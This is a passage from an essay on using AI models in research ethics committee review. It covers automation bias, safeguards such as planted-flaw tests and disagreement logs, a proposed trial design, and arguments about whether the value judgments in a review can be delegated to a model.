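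Reading the protocol before seeing the model's output is the most direct protection against automation bias. In the example, it would keep the reviewer's catch rate at 70% and the pair's at 94%. Sánchez recommends the same order for diagnosis but acknowledges that nobody has evaluated its effect on performance. Because this order saves little time, an office could require it of only one lead reviewer per protocol. That reviewer would also be well placed to notice what the shared summary left out.

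A rule alone would not be enough. Many of the ICML reviewers who broke their policy blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The software could withhold the model's report until the member has submitted her own notes, although a hurried member could type "no concerns" to unlock it.

The closest trial in which a model commented after the reviewer had written took place at ICLR in 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the conference's nearly 45,000 reviews to receive feedback from an AI system. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It was designed not to suggest new criticisms. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control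 group. Blinded researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs, though those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the feedback. The papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly.

The trial shows that busy reviewers will reconsider work they have already finished. A committee could use the same design to help a member turn "consent seems weak" into a request the lecturer can act on, with little risk to the member's independence. But Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers caught more flaws, and a system that adds no criticisms can't point out a hazard the member missed.

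A model should influence reviewers less if it asks questions instead of giving verdicts. A member has to return to the protocol to answer "How will participants get home after the fifth night?", but she can agree that "the risks are low" without checking. Sánchez suggests that this might matter because checking a written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it, whereas in screening a doctor can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked. That could explain why AI has helped with scans more than with open-ended diagnosis, but it is a hypothesis. Questions also influence what a member considers. After answering all eight of a model's questions, she may feel that she has finished, even though the model might have missed an important one.

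In one randomised trial, physicians performed better when they were warned about the model's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with a model's recommendations, three of which contained errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9). An office could copy this cheaply, but the light can turn red only if the other models detect the error, so it would falsely reassure reviewers about any flaw those models all miss.

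Staff could test whether members still read for themselves by planting flaws. They could take an old protocol, remove the plan for monitoring patients' breathing, attach a model report that does not mention the omission, and send it to a reviewer as an ordinary submission. A small number of these tests can detect a serious problem. If members catch 2 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 1% to 32%, and if they catch 14, it is about 46% to 88%. The office would have to tell members in advance that it runs these tests and make sure that no planted protocol ever received a real approval. Each test also takes a volunteer's time, but members who know that some reports are deliberately incomplete have a reason to keep looking.

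Regular reviews without AI would give members practice and could reveal deskilling. Sánchez proposes such audits for clinical units but calls them a research question, because nobody knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. A single committee would need about 356 known flaws in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its catch rate from 70% to 60%. Only a large group of committees could therefore use unaided reviews to measure a modest loss of skill, though a single committee might still find them worth holding for the practice, especially for new members.

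Logs of disagreement are the easiest safeguard to set up but the hardest to interpret. If members reject 5 of a model's 100 recommendations, the log looks the same whether the model was wrong 5 times and they caught every error, or it was wrong 20 times and they caught a quarter. Sánchez adds that a low rate can also come from a run of simple cases or from a workflow that leaves no opportunity to disagree. A high rate can come from vigilance or from people dismissing warnings out of fatigue. A log of responses to the model's flags also omits the flaws that the model never flagged. To interpret the rate, the office has to know how often the model was wrong, which requires either having experienced people review a sample without seeing the model's output or using planted flaws.

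### A trial that would measure the effect

Researchers could test this on old protocols, so no participant would be at risk. They would get permission to use real submissions, remove identifying details, and ask experienced reviewers to agree on two serious flaws to plant in each. The model's report would include one of the two flaws, chosen at random for each reviewer, and leave out the other. The random choice improves on the mammography study, where the cancers that the tool missed may have been harder to see.

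Each reviewer would read some protocols without the model's report, some with the report from the start, and some with the report only after submitting her own notes. The main result would be the share of flaws not mentioned in the report that she finds under each condition. The researchers would also record how many of the mentioned flaws she acts on, how many false concerns she raises and how long she takes.

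Distinguishing a catch rate of 70% from one of 50% takes about 93 readings per condition. Sixty reviewers who each read six protocols, two under each condition, would provide 120 per condition, which leaves some allowance for differences between reviewers. The reading would take 1,080 hours at three hours a protocol, and more if the researchers add protocols without planted flaws so that reviewers don't expect one every time. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but far less than the 75,000 hours that committee members in England give in a year. Reviewers who know they are in a study will probably read more carefully than usual, so the trial might underestimate automation bias.

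Testing for framing effects requires groups of reviewers. The researchers could hold mock meetings of five members and give each panel a model's summary, a staff summary or only the original protocol, then record whether anyone raises the planted problem. Including staff summaries would directly test the objection that committees already rely on other people's reading. About a dozen panels per condition would be enough to detect framing as strong as in the invented example, but a realistic effect would probably require many more.

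The same meetings could test whether a model influences judgments that have no agreed answer. Half of the panels would receive a report rating the sleep study's risk as low, and the other half would receive an otherwise identical report rating it as moderate. If the votes follow the ratings, the researchers can tell that the model is influencing the decision without knowing which rating is right.

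Deskilling would take much longer to study. A national body could randomly choose which committees adopt a model this year and which wait, then ask members of both groups every quarter to review a few planted protocols without AI. The study would have to pool results from many committees to detect anything but a large decline, and run for at least two or three years. By then, most offices would probably have replaced the model they started with.

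## Can the value judgments in a review be handed to a model at all?

Suppose the trials described above showed that reviewers who used a model caught more flaws, and that a model on its own caught more than most boards. Any remaining reason for leaving the decision to people could not then depend on the model making mistakes. Gilbert (2026) notes in *When Medical AI Works Well* that much ethical and regulatory attention to medical AI goes to preventing failures, although some of the technology's most important consequences may come when it works as intended.

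A value judgment is the part of a decision that facts alone cannot settle. Suppose a perfect model predicted for the board that the fourth and fifth nights of the lecturer's sleep study would make the memory results noticeably more precise, but would also cause about 4 of the 40 students to get a lower mark that term. Two members could accept both forecasts and still disagree about whether the extra precision is worth the lower marks, and more data about sleep would not resolve their disagreement.

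### How much each side would delegate

Hosseini and colleagues hold that ethical planning and oversight involve value judgments, so a person must always make the final decision. A model may support committee members but should never issue the determination, whether it belongs to the full committee or to a single reviewer. They add that people must be in charge of the process, not merely involved in it, so that others can hold them accountable. They also want experts in each field to identify tasks too sensitive ever to delegate.

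Some of the people who wrote that paper work for Advarra, the commercial review company, and the paper also lists AAHRPP, the accreditor, among its affiliations. Advarra sells review by people and is preparing AI-powered workflows, so a rule that allows models as support but reserves decisions for people would suit its business. That is a reason to examine the paper's arguments instead of relying on the standing of the people who make them, though it doesn't count against the arguments themselves.

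Porsdam Mann and colleagues are enthusiastic about Chat-IRB, but they partly agree with this. They call weighing competing moral considerations a "quintessentially human" task and leave hard cases and final determinations to people. But they would have the model give a tentative assessment of risks and benefits as a starting point. They respond to the worry that a model lacks empathy by saying that theirs would learn from past examples of people using empathy and judgment in ethics review, though they claim only that this partly addresses the worry.

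Grohmann regards their proposal as a step towards partial automation and confines EthicAlly to the applicant's side. Grohmann accepts that automation may be technically feasible, but objects that a model's mistake could seriously harm participants and leave it unclear who was responsible. A review must also explain why a study is acceptable, and the reasoning a model displays does not always match the processing behind its answer.

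Nickel (2024), in *The Prospect of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Ethics Review*, is more hopeful about committees' use of models. He argues that models could support members, for example by highlighting relevant passages and suggesting precedents and explanations. He thinks committees would be wiser to help develop these tools than to adopt ad hoc ones later.

Seah goes furthest. He once told *Science* that Chat-IRB could handle the mundane matters and free members for the substantial ones. In the SPIRIT interview, he revisits that remark and asks whether there might be good reasons for the model to help with the substantial matters, or even handle them itself.

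None of them proposes letting a model approve a study, but they differ on how much of the reasoning it may do before people vote.

### Objections that a better model would weaken

Many of the objections in Hosseini and colleagues are about current tools, and the paper repeatedly uses words such as "currently" and "today". But it concludes that a person must *always* decide. Objections about error, bias and missing local knowledge can't support that conclusion on their own, because each would weaken as models improved.

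Hosseini and colleagues argue that the mistakes boards make cannot justify adopting tools that make more errors or different ones. That is a fair objection to tools that make more errors, but not to tools that make different ones, because a second reader whose mistakes differ from the board's is more useful than one who repeats them. If a model made fewer serious errors overall, banning it would leave some participants with avoidable injuries. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that people make their mistakes within a framework of norms and responsibilities. That may be true and important, but it concerns who answers for an error, not how many errors there are.

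Bias raises a similar problem. Grohmann mentions that some social scientists suspect biomedical committees of bias against qualitative methods, such as long interviews. A model trained on such a committee's decisions could add that bias to those it already has. An office can test for this, and a better model should show less of it. But for the test, somebody has to define fair treatment of an interview study, and the social scientists and the biomedical members may disagree on the definition.

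Porsdam Mann and colleagues think that retrieval largely solves the problem of local conditions, because staff can add any missing information to the database. This works for facts that somebody has written down, such as the surgeon's hospital having no pharmacist at weekends. It fails when a member knows something that nobody has recorded, such as that the ward's senior nurse is about to retire and her replacement has never worked on a trial. Staff could narrow this gap by recording more of what members know. Hosseini and colleagues also list an institution's tolerance of risk among the local factors. That is harder to look up, because the institution partly decides it each time it approves something.

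Empathy can make a review more accurate, for example by helping the reviewer notice that a frightened patient won't ask questions. A model that pointed this out just as reliably would be as useful for that purpose, whether or not it felt anything. But if participants are also owed the concern of another person, a model can't meet that obligation, however good its output.

### Objections that would remain

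Some objections concern standing, meaning who is entitled to make a decision, however well a machine might make it.

One argument against handing these judgments to a model is that somebody must be answerable for them. A board member who approved the painkiller trial can face the injured patient, explain why she thought the risk acceptable, and lose her seat if the explanation is poor. A model has nothing to lose if its explanation is poor. In the SPIRIT interview, Seah makes a related point about trust, which some philosophers treat as a relation between two agents. He thinks that until people can hold an AI system responsible as they would a person, they should ask whether to rely on it, not whether to trust it.

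A hospital is already responsible for its blood analysers, though, and it could also accept responsibility for a model's decisions, compensate anyone who was injured, and withdraw the model if it performed badly. That would satisfy a patient who wanted money or wanted to protect future patients, but not one who asked why somebody had thought the risk to her was worth taking, because the hospital could offer only the model's record and some text it had generated.

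Boards often do little better at explaining their decisions now, since US rules do not require the minutes to explain an approval that nobody disputed. Answerability is therefore a good reason to require a person who can explain each decision, but it does not justify forbidding that person from using a model's analysis to reach it.

Representation raises different issues. Hosseini and colleagues hold that nothing can replace a biosafety committee's two outside members. A sceptic could reply that two volunteers are a tiny sample. A model given a survey of 2,000 residents might predict the neighbourhood's view of a virus laboratory far better than they could. (In another context, Seah mentions a method that uses public attitudes to shape policy on controversial technologies, without endorsing it.)

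But a forecast of how residents would vote is not their vote. An outside member can question the researcher, change her mind, insist on a condition and tell her neighbours what she learned. She has little authority to speak for them, though, because they did not elect her and may not know she exists. The committee would probably do best to keep both seats and give the survey to the members who hold them. This reasoning does not apply to whether the committee's virologist may use a model.

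Participants take risks largely for the benefit of others, so it seems reasonable for them to expect that a person has thought about what will happen to them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a social expectation that only people should make ethical decisions. They warn that the public, including participants, might see a board's use of models as a disingenuous way of avoiding its duty.

This claim is weakest when relying on human attention makes research less safe. If a patient could choose between a board that misses 30 serious flaws in 100 and a model that misses 5, she could sensibly choose the model. She rarely has to choose, however, because the board can use the model's findings and still consider her case itself. The claim also applies better to some kinds of research than to others. Few people who fill in an anonymous survey about commuting would feel wronged to learn that nobody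 had deliberated over it. Laboratory mice have no view about who considers them, so the case for human judgment there has to rest on answerability. Hosseini and colleagues argue for it on those grounds, citing the committee's responsibility for living beings in the institution's care.

Greater capability would not remove the danger of uniform judgments either. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be With Science* (2025) warns that a handful of models dominate, each with its own biases, and that they could determine which directions science takes if they made the subjective decisions in journal peer review. In animal research, hundreds of committees could end up weighing suffering against knowledge the way one model does, although reasonable people disagree about how to weigh them and no test could show that the model was right.

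Researchers could fairly answer that they have the opposite problem, because boards already treat very similar studies differently. Some of that variation is just inconsistency and protects nobody. But variation is useful when one committee refuses a design that others accept, because somebody may ask why. That question would be less likely to come up if all the committees followed the same advice.

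### Members who are not ethicists

Seah's case for giving models more of the substantial work starts from the people who sit on committees. Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, a conference talk about research ethics committees (RECs), sets out the argument in four premises:

1. Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgments.
2. Making them requires moral expertise, a specialised set of knowledge and skills for identifying and weighing moral considerations.
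3. Committees currently lack this expertise.
4. There are good reasons to believe that certain types of generative AI will have more of it than most committees.

He concludes that committees should use such AI to assist them.

Ordinary experience may be enough for the sleep study, but Seah lists cases where he thinks it is not. One is a study of vaping in a country where vaping is illegal. Another is a country's first human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The most extreme is lethal research on people who have chosen euthanasia where it is legal. A board could easily have no member who has ever thought about that kind of research.

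The third premise has some support. Seah told Kusterbeck that many boards have clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people but no research ethicist or moral philosopher. He adds in his talk that the law does not explicitly require them to have one. *Letter to the Editor*, which discusses research on health policy and health systems, maintains that most committees are not adequately equipped to identify the ethical issues in that field. Hey and colleagues describe formal review in general as more focused on regulatory compliance than on ethics.

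All this shows a lack of training, which does not imply poor judgment. A retired schoolteacher who has never taken an ethics course may be the first to see that students cannot easily refuse their own lecturer. In the slides, Seah infers from the absence of ethicists that these committees "inherently fail" to reach appropriate judgments, then softens this to a risk of failing, which is easier to defend.

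His fourth premise is the weakest. He imagines an AI that is reliable, draws on a comprehensive body of ethics and can reason, and he thinks its output would arguably be comparable to that of a person with moral expertise. His examples include PeterSinger.AI, a chatbot based on the work of the philosopher Peter Singer. Such a system may reproduce a philosopher's arguments well, but philosophers disagree. A model based on Singer's views would give great weight to the suffering of the 60 mice in the painkiller protocol, while one based on the views of Kant, who thought people had no direct duties to animals, would give it much less. A committee would have to make a value judgment to choose between the two before it could defer to either.

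The title of the talk, which asks whether committees should *defer*, also differs from its formal conclusion, which is that they should use AI to *assist* them. A model can assist by raising a point that members had missed, but deferring means accepting its verdict even when they cannot assess it. Seah acknowledged this difficulty when he told Kusterbeck that doctors generally have the training to question a clinical tool, whereas board members may lack the expertise to question a model's ethical output. (Even trained doctors followed bad advice in the experiments described earlier.) Board members who want help because they lack this expertise therefore have difficulty telling good help from bad.

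People sensibly defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient cannot evaluate a surgeon's technique, but she can ask how his previous patients fared. Ethical advice has no comparable record, because good reviewers disagree about what the right advice would have been.

So a reviewer's lack of training is a much better reason for some kinds of help from a model than for others. A model might point out that students could fear for their marks if they refuse to take part, and that a colleague could recruit them instead. The schoolteacher can assess that argument without any philosophy, but she can't assess a score of 2 out of 5 for ethical risk, which gives no reasons.

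Seah accepts that the proper remedy is to appoint ethicists, and he defends deference only as a stopgap until committees do. He adds that human experts are also fallible, and that clinicians, who form the majority of most committees, have to fit reviews around patients and teaching. This is reasonable, but the stopgap could become permanent, because an office that already pays for a model may find it harder to justify an ethicist's salary. Several boards could share one ethicist for the few studies each year that raise unfamiliar questions, and the ethicist could also challenge the model. Seah's case is stronger where no ethicist is available.

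### What a human decision requires

The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* separates recommending a course of action from adopting it, and treats adoption as fundamentally human because even a committee that follows a model without question has decided to use it that way. This is correct, but it offers participants little protection. A board could vote every January to accept all of the model's recommendations for the year, which would be a human decision made without judging any of the studies.

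A person's signature on each study would not add much. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a person's presence does not necessarily help if that person is poorly trained or has no incentive to look. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* lists "accountable endorsement" among the duties that surgeons keep when they use AI, and the phrase also usefully describes a committee member's duty.

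To endorse the sleep study's approval in this sense, a member would need to know that the lecturer marks the participants' work, and to have learned it from the protocol or from someone who had read it. She would also need the time and authority to refuse, without being reprimanded for slowing the queue. She should be able to explain in her own words why the course credit is acceptable and what would have led her to reject it. If she can, she has made a judgment, even if a model first drew her attention to the credit. Pointing only to the model's report would be passing on its recommendation.

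Demanding this of every member for every protocol would be unrealistic, but a board could require it of the one or two who present the study and expect the others to question them.

Grohmann differs from Porsdam Mann and colleagues mainly on whether a tentative risk assessment is already part of the decision. The argument for the assessment is that a draft has no force until the members vote, and judges often work from drafts their clerks have written. The argument against it is that members who read the draft start from the model's conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly observes that people making reproductive decisions can experience a prediction as a recommendation, particularly when it comes from an authoritative interface.

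Whether the model makes the value judgment depends on what its assessment contains. Suppose the model writes that 1 to 3 patients in 100 needed help with breathing in earlier trials of the higher dose, and cites those trials. Committee members can check this, and they still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the model writes that the risks are reasonable, it has made that judgment itself, even if the assessment is called tentative. Separating evidence from judgment this way is imperfect, because somebody has to choose which harms to list, and leaving out humiliation or lost sleep amounts to giving them no weight. Even so, an office could have the model describe the risks without judging whether they are acceptable, and the model would be almost as useful.

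It is easier to insist on this while the tool is still in development, which supports Nickel's advice to get involved early. Otherwise, the vendor will decide whether the first screen shows a list of facts or a verdict.

Some studies need less human judgment than others. The cardiothoracic surgery paper calls for stricter requirements the more an AI system shapes decisions that are irreversible, depend on people's preferences or distribute benefits and burdens. By that standard, an office might let the commuting survey through after a model classified it and staff looked it over quickly, while members weighed the painkiller doses themselves. Hosseini and colleagues would disagree, since they think AI should only complement human skills even where the risks are minimal. Their reasons seem weakest for minimal-risk studies, because there is little harm for anyone to answer for. A person should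 still confirm that the risks are minimal.

It also matters when members consult the model. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports interviews with clinicians who detect melanoma. They described AI as an expert guide before the clinician's decision, a second opinion when a decision remained unresolved, and a check afterward. The second-opinion role could suit a committee well, because members would turn to the model only after finding out what they disagreed about. If a board of five had split three to two over the course credit, the model could set out the best case for each side, and members could compare it with the view they already held. The model might still change the result, but a member who switched her vote could tell the lecturer which argument had persuaded her, and her colleagues could tell her if they thought it was a bad one.
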